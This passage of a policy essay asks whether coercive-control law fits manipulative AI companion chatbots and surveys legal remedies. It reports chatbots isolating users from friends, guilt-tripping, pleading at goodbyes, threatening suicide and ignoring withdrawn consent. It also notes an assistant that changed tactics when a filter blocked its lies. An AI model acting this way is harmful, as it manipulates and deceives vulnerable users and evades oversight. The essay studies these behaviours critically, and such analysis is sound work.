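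Fiction also makes conversation records harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues set aside 41 of 155 donated histories because they were entirely role-play. If Owen had been writing a story about a lonely man and a jealous machine, the same words would mean something different. Moore and colleagues revised their tool many times before it could distinguish role-play reasonably well, and it still made mistakes.

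Even when a user is isolated, the chatbot may not be the cause. Nguyen's coders recorded harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI. If a user told the chatbot they were unhappy because of a divorce, the coders treated the unhappiness as background. Investigators should follow the same rule and look for other explanations, such as a new job or an illness, in the weeks before the user's contact with other people declined.

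The working definition does not require proof that Owen lost his friends, but a court awarding him compensation would need to know what happened. The simplest way to find out is to ask him whom he has been seeing and when that changed, and to ask his friends too if he agrees. His answers may be incomplete, particularly if he now shares the companion's opinion of his friends, but his phone records could show when he stopped calling them.

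## Where the comparison with an abusive partner fails

Owen's record meets the working definition, but his companion's provider could accept every count in that record and still object that coercive control law is the wrong source for the definition. Nobody frightened Owen, he chose the companion himself, and he could have deleted the app on any evening. An abused wife's situation usually differs on all three points. Some of these differences matter less than they first appear to, but others limit what we can claim for a definition based on coercive control.

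### Fear

One abuser hid gold coins around the house for his partner to find while she did the housework. When he came home he held out his hand for them, and if any were missing he punished her for not cleaning properly. Wiener (2017) recounts this in *Seeing What is 'Invisible in Plain Sight'*, a study based on interviews and focus groups with 30 survivors, advisers and police officers in London and the south-east of England.

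The coins closely fit the model behind the survey by Dutton and colleagues, in which a credible threat backs each demand. The abuser begins by "setting the stage". He shows that he is able and willing to do harm, exploits his partner's vulnerabilities, wears down her resistance and encourages her attachment to him. When he makes a demand, she judges how likely he is to carry out the threat, and she may obey, resist or do some of each. He must also watch her, or appear to, because he cannot punish disobedience he does not know about. If she disobeys, he may punish her.

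Coercion in this sense differs from force because it leaves the victim a choice. A man who carries his wife out of a room uses force, but he coerces her if she could stay and he would punish her for it. Wiener stresses that victims' fear rests on a realistic view of what the man might do.

A companion chatbot usually demands nothing and threatens nothing. Ruth would have paid no penalty for going to dinner with her colleagues.

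One reply is that coercion is only half of coercive control. Stark defines the other half, control, as obedience obtained indirectly, through deprivation. Only the last of the five relevant effects in Scottish law mentions fear, so a court could find that someone had isolated his partner, or made her dependent, without finding that he had frightened her.

That is a correct reading of the statute but a less convincing description of abuse. Stark and Hester still list fear among the causes when they discuss women who become trapped without notable violence. They also cite a Finnish survey in which a group of older women who had not been physically assaulted for an average of ten years reported more fear and depression than younger women whose partners were still assaulting them. Documented cases of control without violence are therefore poor evidence that control can occur without fear.

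There is a better reply for a few chatbots. Dutton and colleagues count withholding a reward as punishment, and their list of threats includes leaving the relationship. The jealous companion in Chen and Hiniker's interviews became slightly warmer once its user started calling her boyfriend a "boy best friend". The Character.AI companion's suicide threat fits the model even more closely. Whether such a threat is credible depends on who hears it, and someone who half believes her companion can suffer may take it seriously.

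Sulking is also common between people who love each other. Dutton's team asked its expert advisers how to distinguish everyday coercion from the abusive kind. A chatbot that sulks is probably closer to the everyday kind, and Ruth's and Owen's chatbots didn't even sulk.

Without fear, it is harder to explain why small gestures have large effects. A single strangling on the honeymoon gave a towel its meaning for six years, which explains why the wife gave in when she saw it. No such event lies behind the chatbot's message to Owen, "Have fun. I hope she asks about you this time." If that message affects him, it does so through its content or through repetition. An investigator therefore can't infer a regime of control from one small gesture by a chatbot, and needs more direct evidence of influence than a prosecutor might need in a marriage.

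### Leaving

Leaving an abusive partner can get a woman killed, but deleting Replika carries no such risk. Stark called coercive control a capture crime because the victim cannot leave. Even when she does leave, the abuse often continues. Stark and Hester quote a study in which more than 90 percent of women experienced abuse after separation, and Wiener warns that escape does not necessarily make the victim safe.

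McGlynn and colleagues nevertheless see a parallel. They write that chatbots' emotional manipulation intensifies when a user is about to go, and that women face the greatest risk of homicide and serious injury when they try to leave an abuser. The timing is similar, but the harm is not, since users in the farewell experiments delayed leaving by only a minute or so. De Freitas's audit also looked only at replies to goodbyes, so it cannot show that the pressure increased when users tried to leave.

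People also stay in relationships for reasons other than danger. A user may be attached to a companion and unwilling to lose the history they share. Kirk and colleagues tested part of this idea in their month-long trials. In the main trial, they asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior, and asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended.

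People who used the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher on sadness than people who used the relationship-avoiding versions. Sadness rose over the month in every condition, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They also felt less and less understood by the chatbot over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which in its severe form is a feature of drug and gambling addictions.

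These results support the idea that someone can stay attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. But 6 points of sadness is very far from captivity. The researchers also decided when the conversations ended, so nobody had to try to leave. Giving the model a shared history with users, through access to earlier chats, made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. But that history was only four weeks of short conversations, and the result may not hold for someone who has talked to the same companion for two years.

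If wanting without liking is the mechanism, gambling may be a better comparison than an abusive relationship. A slot machine can keep someone playing after he stops enjoying it, without frightening him or criticizing his friends. The gambling comparison explains dependence fairly well, but it is less useful for explaining isolation, where the content of the messages matters.

Some users have much stronger ties than the people in the trial. P1, a woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, told her companion that it had saved her and helped keep her alive. She also complained that it no longer sent her flowers and poems, and that it seemed less invested in the relationship. Losing this companion would probably have hurt her badly, but that pain would not show that it was holding her captive, because losing a good friend hurts too.

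Wiener criticizes police for assuming that a victim is free to decide between violent incidents, when her fear continues through the quiet periods. That assumption is usually closer to the truth for chatbot users. Someone who has put down her phone may miss her companion, but it cannot come to her door. Telling her to "just close the app" is therefore usually more reasonable than asking an abused woman why she doesn't just leave, though the two may sound alike.

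The idea of capture therefore does not transfer to most chatbots. The working definition requires only that the conduct would obstruct leaving, which is a weaker condition. To apply it fairly, an observer should count obstacles the provider has added, such as pleading at every goodbye or a cancellation page that is hard to find, but not attachment alone. A provider could also make leaving easier by letting users take their conversations with them, which some of Nguyen's participants could already do by exporting their chat histories.

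Being able to leave also does not undo isolation. Ruth could delete her chatbot tonight, but she would still have to repair her relationship with a sister she has not confided in for weeks.

### Purpose

Wiener describes a husband who phoned his wife at work every hour. The calls seemed innocent when she asked the police for help, and their significance became clear only after her murder. A worried husband might have made the same calls. For Wiener, the difference is the abuser's intent to control his partner. Research in Practice's *Coercive control impacts on children and young people in the family environment* (2018), a literature review, notes that various studies also describe control as goal-oriented or intentional.

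A companion app that sends hourly notifications does not do so out of jealousy. If a series of acts needs a purpose to count as coercive control, the app's notifications seem not to qualify.

An optimization target can explain some of what an abusive partner's purpose explains, such as why behaviors that look unrelated occur together. A remark about Ruth's sister, a question just as she is leaving and a notification at nine in the evening may all have survived testing because they brought users back. The target also helps predict what happens when someone blocks one of these behaviors. An abuser whose wife changes her phone password may find another way to check on her, which suggests he has a strategy. Similarly, the booking assistant in the experiment by Williams and colleagues switched tactics once filtering stopped its lies.

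In one respect, the evidence can be better for a model than for an abusive partner. An engineer can train a second copy of the model with a different target and see whether the behavior disappears, which is an experiment no one can run on a person.

Research on people also relies on inference. Dutton and colleagues point out that the sociologist Michael Johnson distinguished types of violent couples by a "motive to control" but tested his theory by measuring tactics, not motives. They left open whether behavior can be coercively controlling without intent, and whether harmless-looking behavior can be controlling if the intent is there. Their model also allows that earlier violence in a household can make later situations coercive, even if the abuser has no specific intent to control on those occasions.

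Engagement and domination are different goals. An abusive husband wants obedience, and isolating his wife helps him get it. A provider that trains for return visits gains nothing from obedience as such. If Owen had seen more of his friends and still opened the app just as often, his companion would have scored equally well. His isolation was a by-product, like pollution from a factory. A company that knowingly lets such harm continue can deserve severe blame, but it commits a different wrong from the one Stark and Wiener describe.

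A model's training target does not always explain its possessive messages. If a user asks for a possessive boyfriend, a model that follows the character description will produce such messages whatever the provider trained it for. An investigator therefore has to check both the target and the character description instead of inferring one from the other.

An optimization target can therefore replace intent as what makes separate acts a pattern, which is all the working definition requires. But it cannot make that pattern domination, so finding that a chatbot manipulated someone should not carry the same moral weight as finding that a man abused his wife.

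### Consent

Stark testified in Sally Challen's appeal that abusers use "non-consensual, non-reciprocal tactics" over a long period to subjugate a partner. People choose their AI companions, often pay for them and may write their personalities. One of Nguyen's participants talked to a character playing a former girlfriend who, in the story, kept seeking attention and reassurance after the breakup. To someone who didn't know the story, her messages might look like harassment.

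Many users also say that companions help them, and some credit a companion with easing suicidal thoughts. P1's case is difficult because it includes both help and signs of strain. Her companion encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. It also constantly expressed support and admiration, and she then said she felt "really guilty" for not making more time for it. It would be wrong to call her a victim because of that remark alone, or to dismiss her guilt because she was grateful.

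Abusive relationships often begin with something the victim welcomes. One survivor told Wiener that her first three months with her partner were "like being in a complete bubble", when he talked about needing absolute loyalty and transparency. The attention flattered the women in Wiener's study, who did not yet understand what it was for. McGlynn and colleagues compare this "love-bombing" with a legal case against Replika over its alleged practice of sending emotionally intimate messages early on to get users hooked.

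A user can agree to have a companion, even a flirtatious one, without agreeing to advances she has just refused. Some Replika users quoted by McGlynn and colleagues had repeatedly told the app that they were not interested in sexual conversation, but it continued. The researchers examined the public documents for Replika and ChatGPT and found no description of a mechanism for detecting when a user withdraws consent or feels uncomfortable.

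Consent to a slow change is harder to judge. Ruth agreed to each conversation, but nobody asked whether she agreed to stop confiding in her sister. She also didn't know that the provider had trained the chatbot partly on return visits, the fact most relevant to deciding how much to trust its remarks about her family.

Stark and Hester discuss interviews with divorcing mothers in which the most common pattern of control was "constraint through commitment". One or both spouses limited the other, or themselves, to keep the marriage going and manage the children. Fewer women described "constraint through force", in which husbands used the same social expectations to take away their wives' freedom. So researchers do not treat every restriction in a relationship as abuse, and some restrictions users accept from a companion may be closer to commitment. But a chatbot makes no sacrifice in return,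 even when P1 feels that she owes it more of her time.

Consent should therefore count heavily when the user asked for the specific behavior, understood its purpose and could stop it. Marta's reminders pass that test, because they ended when she turned them off. If a man asks for a jealous AI girlfriend and enjoys the drama, an observer should be slow to decide that he is wrong about his own interests. That would change if he told it to stop criticizing his brother and it continued.

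### Coercion is not manipulation

The philosophers discussed earlier distinguish coercion, which leaves people able to see why they gave in, from manipulation, which interferes with how they decide. Dutton and colleagues' model similarly treats manipulation as one way an abuser sets the stage for coercion, alongside creating a sense of debt and encouraging attachment. The coercion comes afterwards, when the abuser makes a demand and a threat. A chatbot that only manipulates makes no such demand or threat, so under this model it does not coerce.

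Wiener's survivors and their advisers disliked the phrase "setting the stage", which they found too neutral and too tied to a particular time. They preferred "grooming", which in their accounts combined courtship, fear, emotional abuse and isolation. Apart from the fear, grooming is much closer to what worries people about companion chatbots than the coins or the towel are. One adviser explained how an abuser turns a woman against her friends by telling her that they are only using her because she is so nice, a message that Owen's companion could also have sent.

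The legal concept contains a good description of manipulation, although its name refers to something else. Two invented cases show that the concept is still not a complete definition.

Manipulation does not require a pattern. Suppose an AI assistant that can read a woman's email tells her once, falsely, that her brother has asked her to stop writing to him. She is too hurt to check, and for the next year she talks to the assistant in the evenings instead. Almost anyone would call this manipulation, but the working definition misses it because one lie is not a course of conduct. A drafter could count a single message as a course of conduct, but that would defeat the purpose of borrowing a standard based on patterns. It makes more sense to leave a lie like this to rules against deception, which can apply to a single statement.

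The three conditions may not be sufficient either. Tomas uses a companion app whose maker discloses on the first screen that it trains the app to bring people back. The app never lies, pleads or comments on his friends. He finds it better company than anyone he knows, and after three months he can't get through an evening without it and is failing his courses. The maker's tests had shown this would happen to many people like him. A reasonable observer would expect dependence, the conduct serves engagement, and Tomas's interests do not justify it, so all three conditions hold. Yet it is hard to say how the app has manipulated him. Cigarettes also produce dependence and repeat sales, and people do not usually say that cigarettes manipulate smokers.

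Real chatbots can produce a milder effect without much charm. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month even among people whose chatbot had been made cold and formal. Some of Nguyen's participants depended on chatbots that gave sensible advice. One woman's companion encouraged her to talk to other people and see a therapist, but she replied that she could not afford one. She later told it that she would always love it. Only the last clause of the definition excludes what that chatbot did, because her interests probably justify it.

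Klenk's account would still cover Tomas, because the provider did not care whether he had good reasons to return. Anyone who finds that too broad would need to add a fourth condition to the definition, such as requiring that the conduct rely on pressure, a false impression or a weakness in the user's judgment, and not just on being enjoyable. Owen's case would meet this condition because his companion belittled his friends, and Ruth's would probably meet it because she misunderstood why she was getting such sympathetic replies. But an observer would again have to settle some of the philosophical disputes that the legal wording was meant to avoid. Without the fourth condition, the definition identifies a kind of harmful design that overlaps with manipulation but is not the same thing.

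### Inequality between the sexes

Stark thinks that coercive control of women by male partners differs from similar tactics in institutions or other relationships because it is so closely tied to sexual inequality. For example, a husband who inspects the cleaning relies on an old expectation that cleaning is his wife's job. Applying the term to a software product removes the connection to sexual inequality from its meaning.

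Researchers have resisted extending coercive control to cases much closer to Stark's original subject than chatbots. Wiener would leave out teenagers who abuse a parent, and Johnson hesitated to apply models of heterosexual abuse to gay and lesbian couples. Early critics of the English offense feared that a broad reading would let men claim their partners were controlling them.

Some evidence suggests that the concept of coercive control can apply beyond its original setting, men's abuse of women. Stark and Hester describe research by Claire Renzetti on violence in lesbian relationships, where the partners had no ready-made gender roles to follow. She found that the greater the difference in power between them, the more severe the abuse. If power is what matters, the provider of an AI companion has plenty, since it can rewrite the companion's personality, raise the price or shut the service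 down. But companies in many industries have power over their customers, and consumer law already has terms for the misuse of that power.

McGlynn and colleagues know this debate well but still use the term for chatbots, because chatbots behave in ways that would be "red flags" between people. Young people already find it difficult to recognize coercive control. If they get used to a companion that sulks when they go out, they may come to see this as normal in a boyfriend. The researchers expect the danger to grow as more people use AI companions, with girls and young women most at risk.

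This is a good reason to point out the resemblance, especially in schools. It is a weaker reason to use the same legal category, because it concerns what users may learn to tolerate from other people rather than what the chatbot has done to them. It is also a prediction, and testing it would require following young users into their later relationships.

According to their report, most users of companion apps are men, so the chatbot applying the pressure often presents itself as a woman. This complicates the gender argument. Writing about sexual harassment by chatbots, McGlynn and colleagues attribute the gendered harm to the products' design, because these companions act out the idea that women are endlessly attentive and sexually available. That is a reasonable criticism of the products. But if official statistics counted their users as victims of coercive control, the figures would show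 large numbers of men controlled by apparently female partners, which is close to what the early critics feared.

The best way to avoid this is to borrow the law's structure without using its name. The conditions in the working definition don't depend on the words "coercive control", so a regulator could apply them without calling a provider an abuser or a user a victim of domestic abuse. Teachers could still use the comparison, because a girl who has learned to recognize a guilt trip from an app may recognize one sooner from a boyfriend.

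## Legal routes for a pattern-based definition

A regulator that borrows the structure of coercive control law still needs a legal power to act on what it finds. Lawmakers could widen the existing crime of coercive control, create a new crime or add a pattern test to product rules. Article 5 of the EU AI Act might already cover Ruth's case, but its wording is unclear on this. The table compares the other routes.

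| Route | Who enforces it | What has to be shown | The forty messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider coercive control offense (proposed) | Police and prosecutors | Controlling or coercive behavior, a serious effect and a guilty person | No offense, because Ruth felt no alarm or distress |
| Dangerous deployment offense (proposed) | Police and prosecutors, or users in a civil claim | A substantial risk of content that contributes to serious harm | An offense only if isolation is serious psychological harm |
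| Licensing based on family law (proposed) | A licensing agency | That the product is safe enough to sell | Depends on what the provider's tests reveal |
| New York and California chatbot laws | New York's attorney general; injured users in California | A missing notice or safeguard | No violation |
| Product liability | Injured users | A defect, an injury and a causal link | A weak claim unless Ruth becomes ill |
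| Consumer law | Consumer agencies | A practice that unfairly changes people's choices | Possible, mainly because Ruth did not know about the training target |
| General duty of care (proposed) | A regulator or the courts | Failure to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm | A likely breach if the provider ignored the pattern |

### Coercive control outside the family

Campaigners in England have wanted for years to extend the coercive control offense to cults and other organizations. *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in the Wider Community* (2022), by the charity the Family Survival Trust, proposes such a law. The idea received more attention when The Guardian (2026) ran a piece questioning the offense's restriction to intimate and family relationships. That September, according to Social Care Today, campaigners led by Rachael Reign of Surviving Universal UK asked the government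 for a national call for evidence on spiritual and cultic abuse.

The UK Parliament petition *Extend Section 76 to protect victims of institutional coercive control* would go further by covering employers, religious organizations, care providers and other institutions, on the ground that the psychological damage does not depend on the relationship. The page shows 30 signatures, and a petition needs 10,000 to get a government response.

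The government had already refused to extend the offense to extremist groups, cults and gangs. In a written answer in February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Domestic Abuse* (2026), the Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that Parliament had designed the offense for people who are "personally connected". She argued that extending it to these groups would make it harder for police to identify, investigate and prosecute.

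A wider relationship test would remove only one obstacle to applying the offence to AI. Even if Parliament adopted the petition's wording and a court accepted that a chatbot company is an institution, prosecutors would still need a victim who had felt fear, or serious alarm or distress, and a person whose guilt they could attribute to the company. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide might meet the first requirement, but Ruth would not.

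A committee of the Parliament of Victoria, Australia, took 291 submissions on cults and similar groups and published its findings in July 2026 as *Coercion and harm in high-control groups*. It found that dress codes, demands for money and limits on friendships may each fall below the threshold for a crime, yet cause serious harm in combination. It therefore wants courts to assess the pattern as a whole.

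The committee nevertheless advised against extending family violence law to cover groups. Authority in a group may be spread among many people, and the person applying the pressure can change from month to month. Some of those people are victims themselves. The committee feared that extending the law would confuse the courts and lead police to mistake victims for perpetrators. It recommended a separate offense, with the state's law reform commission to report on the options by July 2028 and legislation to follow by February 2029.

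The case for a separate law also applies to chatbots, whose behavior may result from several teams and successive models. The committee wants to focus blame on those who "create, maintain, and benefit from systems of control", which could describe a provider. The committee would also let prosecutors rely on what a defendant should have known.

However, the recommended threshold is very high. The control would have to be "sufficiently total or pervasive" that the victim could no longer lead her own life or make up her own mind. Ruth goes to work every day and makes nearly all her own decisions, so her case falls far short of that threshold. A user and a chatbot also aren't a group in any ordinary sense.

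The committee would also prevent defendants from relying on consent that coercive conditions had produced. That rule is reasonable when someone would lose her home and family by leaving a sect. For companion apps, it could let a court disregard what contented adults say about their own lives, so it would be safe only with a similarly high threshold.

The Australian Christian Lobby opposes even the narrower proposal. It told The Daily Aus, for the article *Victorian inquiry report leaks details of cult survivors*, that existing criminal law is sufficient and that a new offense could infringe religious freedom. The Parliament of Victoria expired on 3 November 2026 ahead of an election, which leaves the legislation to the next parliament.

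### An offense of dangerous deployment

McGlynn and colleagues propose a crime that does not require a relationship. A person or company would commit it by deploying a dangerous AI chatbot, meaning one with a "substantial risk" of generating certain kinds of content. One kind is content that causes or contributes to serious physical or psychological harm to a user. The others are illegal sexual images, simulations of rape or of sex with a child under 13, and help with serious crimes listed in the UK's Online Safety Act.

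They compare this with dangerous driving and selling unsafe food, which are crimes even if nobody gets hurt. Deployment would continue for as long as the chatbot was available, so a company could become guilty if an update made a safe product dangerous. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. People harmed or put at risk by the content could also sue for damages or a court order to stop it.

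The defendant would have a defense if it proved it had taken "all reasonable steps" to deal with the risks. A court could consider how the company tested the chatbot, whether it enforced its own policies, whether it released the product in phases, how it checked users' ages, and what it fixed afterwards.

This defense would do most of the work, because a large provider could hardly avoid creating a substantial risk. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming any given user, and two million people use it. The chance that it harms at least one of them is

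1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^2,000,000 ≈ 86 percent

A drafter would need to specify whether a court should measure the risk across all users or to one typical user. If the court measured it across all users, nearly every popular chatbot would count as dangerous, and the outcome would depend on whether the provider had been careful. But a product that harmed thousands of people might not count as dangerous if the court considered only the risk to a typical user.

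The burden of proof is also open to objection, since an executive could go to prison for failing to prove that her company had been careful. English workplace safety law similarly requires employers to prove that they did what was reasonably practicable. That is a good precedent for fining companies but a weaker one for imprisoning people under a standard that nobody has yet worked out for chatbots.

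The careful provider imagined earlier would have a strong defense, but the one that ignored its own test results would not. Prosecutors would first have to show a risk of serious psychological harm, though, and Ruth may have suffered none. The draft also doesn't say whether messages can be considered together when deciding if "content" is harmful. Each of Ruth's forty messages arguably contributed to what happened, but there would be less room for dispute in court if the text covered content that causes harm "alone or in combination".

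Parliament debated related offenses in spring 2026. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, proposed several amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. One, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism, or to supply a chatbot without first assessing that risk. Kidron complained that the government's alternative did not address "the coercive elements of control" and that police have no perpetrator to pursue when a chatbot entraps a child. According to Parallel Parliament, a supporter said in a later debate that her amendments would outlaw "coercive design".

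In April, the House of Commons rejected proposals to criminalize developers of harmful chatbots, according to Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026). Accounts of the final Act differ. The law firm Wiggin's summary, *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, lists an offense of supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, which is difficult to reconcile with that vote. They agree that the Act lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with AI, a power the House of Commons Library also describes.

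According to Wiggin's quotation, that power covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or facilitate priority offenses. Coercive control between partners is a priority offense, so ministers could make rules about chatbots that help a man monitor his wife. The power as quoted would not cover a chatbot's own messages to Ruth, because they are not illegal content and do not help anyone commit a crime.

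### Family law and the "Possessive Boyfriend"

Clare Huntington, a family law professor at Columbia, argues that family law is useful because it has long dealt with people whose attachment to someone more powerful makes them vulnerable. She does not want the law to treat chatbots as people. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, she says that users who feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot are really in one with a technology company.

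Huntington's best-known example is an AI companion called "Possessive Boyfriend". She says its behaviors match, one for one, a list of warning signs from the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. The company that offers it recently restricted minors' access. Huntington approves, but thinks lawmakers should not wait for companies to decide whether to sell such a character to a 13-year-old.

Huntington is much more cautious about adults. Family law gives them broad freedom to choose their relationships, and few American states allow legal action over emotional abuse between adults. She says that deciding what counts as emotional abuse is subjective and raises questions about protected speech. Even California's protective orders against coercive control are available only in domestic violence cases.

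The "Possessive Boyfriend" is also an easier case than Ruth's chatbot. Its name describes what the character will do, so a reviewer could ban it for children without reading a conversation. Ruth's chatbot had no such description, and its forty messages don't match any obvious list of warning signs.

Huntington's gatekeeping idea could help more. States license therapists before anyone has been harmed, because clients depend on them and can't easily judge their competence. She proposes similar requirements for mental health apps that use AI companions. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* lists questions regulators could ask, including whether users can detach, whether they know the empathy is synthetic, and whether the product has safeguards against overreliance and coercive intimacy.

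A licensing agency could add a test in which the provider must show that its chatbot does not gradually steer simulated users away from other people over twelve weeks. Nobody would then have to prove harm afterwards. But licensing delays useful products as well as harmful ones, and the available studies of isolation are too short to support a reliable pass mark.

Huntington created her own companion, Edith, and texted with her for about 35 minutes on the subway ride home about an annoying day at work. She felt better afterward. Ordinarily she might have brooded on the train and then told her husband. An agency worried about isolation would want to know whether users who do this on many evenings still talk to their partners about their day. It should also count the relief as a benefit.

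### The New York and California laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's at the start of 2026. Both refer to sustained relationships when defining which products they cover. New York's covers systems that simulate "a sustained human or human-like relationship", and California's covers those able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". These definitions do not make it unlawful to cause dependence or isolation over many interactions.

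The duties are more limited. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello compare them in detail in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026). New York requires providers to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. California requires similar reminders for minors and for adults whom the chatbot might mislead. Both states require providers to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and California also requires them to take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors.

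Ruth's provider could comply with all of this and still send the same forty messages. She always knew she was talking to software, so she would have learned nothing new from a reminder. Fraser and colleagues cite research showing that people can be fully aware they are talking to software and still respond emotionally. The three-hour interval also restarts with each conversation, whereas the pattern in Ruth's case developed over three months.

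The choice of which products to cover also matters. New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for" tasks such as research or improving efficiency, which leaves it unclear whether ChatGPT is covered. California excludes only systems "used only for" such purposes, so it appears to cover ChatGPT. A drafter should follow California, since several of the most serious allegations of isolation concern general-purpose assistants.

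California's law gives victims a right to sue, but New York's leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Fraser and colleagues incorrectly describe both laws as giving victims that right. Private lawsuits can be slow and expensive, and a person who does not realize she has become isolated is unlikely to start one.

Australia's industry code offers a more flexible model. Companies drafted it, and the eSafety Commissioner approved it and can seek penalties of up to 49.9 million Australian dollars. Providers must assess risks in writing, handle complaints and report each year. The code concentrates on harmful content such as pornography and self-harm material, so it would not currently cover Ruth's messages. But it requires providers to consider the commissioner's future guidance, which Fraser and colleagues think could cover harmful relationships. The commissioner could then recommend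 checking records for gradual isolation without waiting for a new statute.

### Product liability and consumer law

Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that American judges should apply product liability to AI software. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, this would let users claim that a chatbot was defectively designed or that the company failed to warn them of a foreseeable risk.

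In many American states, someone who alleges a defective design has to show that a safer alternative was available at reasonable cost. In the case of the two invented policies, an injured user of Policy B, which discourages leaving, could point to Policy A as the safer design. The provider would reply that A reduces use by 44 minutes a week, but that reduction harms the company and not necessarily the user. She wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate her. She also wouldn't have to show that any single message was wrongful, because this approach treats the policy as the defect.

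Ruth would struggle to show a legally recognized injury. American courts generally restrict claims for emotional harm without physical injury, and losing touch with a sister is not an illness. A new EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". If Ruth developed depression, she might have a claim under the directive, though she would still have to link the illness to a defect. Product liability therefore suits the bereaved families better than people who have gradually become isolated.

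A claim that the company failed to warn her has a different weakness. The company could meet a duty to warn by disclosing on the first screen that it trains the chatbot to bring users back. Tomas's app made this disclosure, and he still became dependent.

Consumer law can apply before a user becomes ill. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits aggressive practices that significantly impair consumers' freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Authorities must assess a practice "taking account of all its features and circumstances", including its persistence, which is close to a pattern-based standard. Relevant circumstances would include any obstacle to canceling a subscription and the features that the European consumer organization BEUC identified in companion chatbots, such as memory and emotional mirroring.

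An aggressive practice requires pressure, which fits Owen's companion better than Ruth's. Ruth's best argument would use the directive's rule on misleading omissions, which a trader may breach by failing to reveal the commercial intent of a practice when the context does not make it apparent. Ruth thought she was getting sympathy, and did not know that it had been selected partly because it led to return visits. A consumer authority would have to show that the omission would probably have affected an average consumer's decisions about the service. The European Commission interprets such decisions broadly, to include continuing to use a service. But the provider could argue that a remark about Ruth's sister is too far removed from any sale to be a commercial practice.

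In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Ruth could hardly avoid a pattern she didn't notice. But since 1980 the commission's policy has been that emotional harm ordinarily doesn't make a practice unfair. The commission has opened an inquiry into AI companions' effects on children, and may find substantial injury easier to establish for them.

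### Free speech in the United States

All the American routes face the objection that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's messages as speech. Courts have not decided whether AI output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court will decide the question in that case. Even if a chatbot has no First Amendment rights, its users may have a right to read its output.

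A law that punished a chatbot for discouraging contact with relatives would restrict speech based on its content, and American courts are usually hostile to such laws. Novelists are free to write about jealous boyfriends, newspaper columnists are free to advise readers to avoid difficult relatives, and adults are free to buy the work of either.

A law that protects children is easier to defend, but it could still be struck down. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. A company could rely on that decision to defend selling "Possessive Boyfriend" to teenagers. The state would answer that a video game does not give a child months of personalized attention.

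The reasonable-person test was not enough to support a conviction in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). A man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a singer he had never met. Some were menacing, while others were as ordinary as an offer to pick something up from the store. Colorado convicted him based on how a reasonable person would understand the messages. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to show he was at least reckless about whether they would be taken as threats.

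That case concerned criminal punishment for threats, and the court did not consider products. But even though the Constitution does not protect true threats, prosecutors still had to prove something about the speaker's state of mind. They would probably have to prove at least as much to imprison someone for Ruth's friendly messages. In the United States, the working definition is therefore much safer in a civil rule for products than as the definition of a crime.

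Lawmakers could also regulate how a company trains its chatbot instead of what the chatbot may say. A rule against training children's companion chatbots to increase return visits would be easier to defend than a rule about speech because it would apply regardless of topic or opinion, though companies could reply that training is how they decide what their product expresses. The Supreme Court left a related question open in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), saying it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behavior.

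Design is also harder to separate from speech than regulators would like. People object to the training target only because the messages it produces affect people. Ruth lost her confidants because of what she read, so a court might conclude that the government's real concern was the words. A rule that requires testing, audits and disclosure restricts speech less than one that bans certain replies, and has a better chance of surviving a court challenge.

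### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues think rules about specific risks will always leave gaps, because companies profit from users' reliance and control the conditions under which it develops. They propose an open-ended duty of care that would require providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Providers could not satisfy this duty just by completing a checklist.

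They expect companies to complain that nobody could tell in advance what such a duty required. They write that similar pressure caused the UK to replace its early plan for a broad online duty with fairly specific rules, which protect companies that follow them. They suggest courts could limit the duty with familiar ideas such as reasonableness, but leave the details to later work.

The working definition could supply some of the missing detail. A regulator would publish it as guidance, with a method for checking samples of twelve-week records. If an audit found the pattern, the provider would have to explain what it knew, what it had tested and how it had responded. A finding of manipulation would start the inquiry into liability but not decide it. Passing the audit should not give the provider complete protection either, or the duty would become the checklist that Fraser and colleagues want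 to avoid.

The requirement to act in users' best interests may be unnecessary. Lawyers and trustees accept such a duty, but a subscription company would struggle to know when it had to advise a contented customer to cancel. An enforceable duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm would cover the forty messages, provided the statute names serious isolation and dependence as harms. Without those words, a provider could argue that Ruth had merely changed her habits.

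Such a duty would work best through a regulator that can demand records and order changes to a product. It could require Ruth's provider to stop rewarding replies that keep users away from other people, and to check whether the next version still produces such replies. A duty enforced only by individual lawsuits would depend on users noticing what had happened to them. Ruth might get no compensation, because she has no illness or financial loss to claim for, but the regulator could still act.
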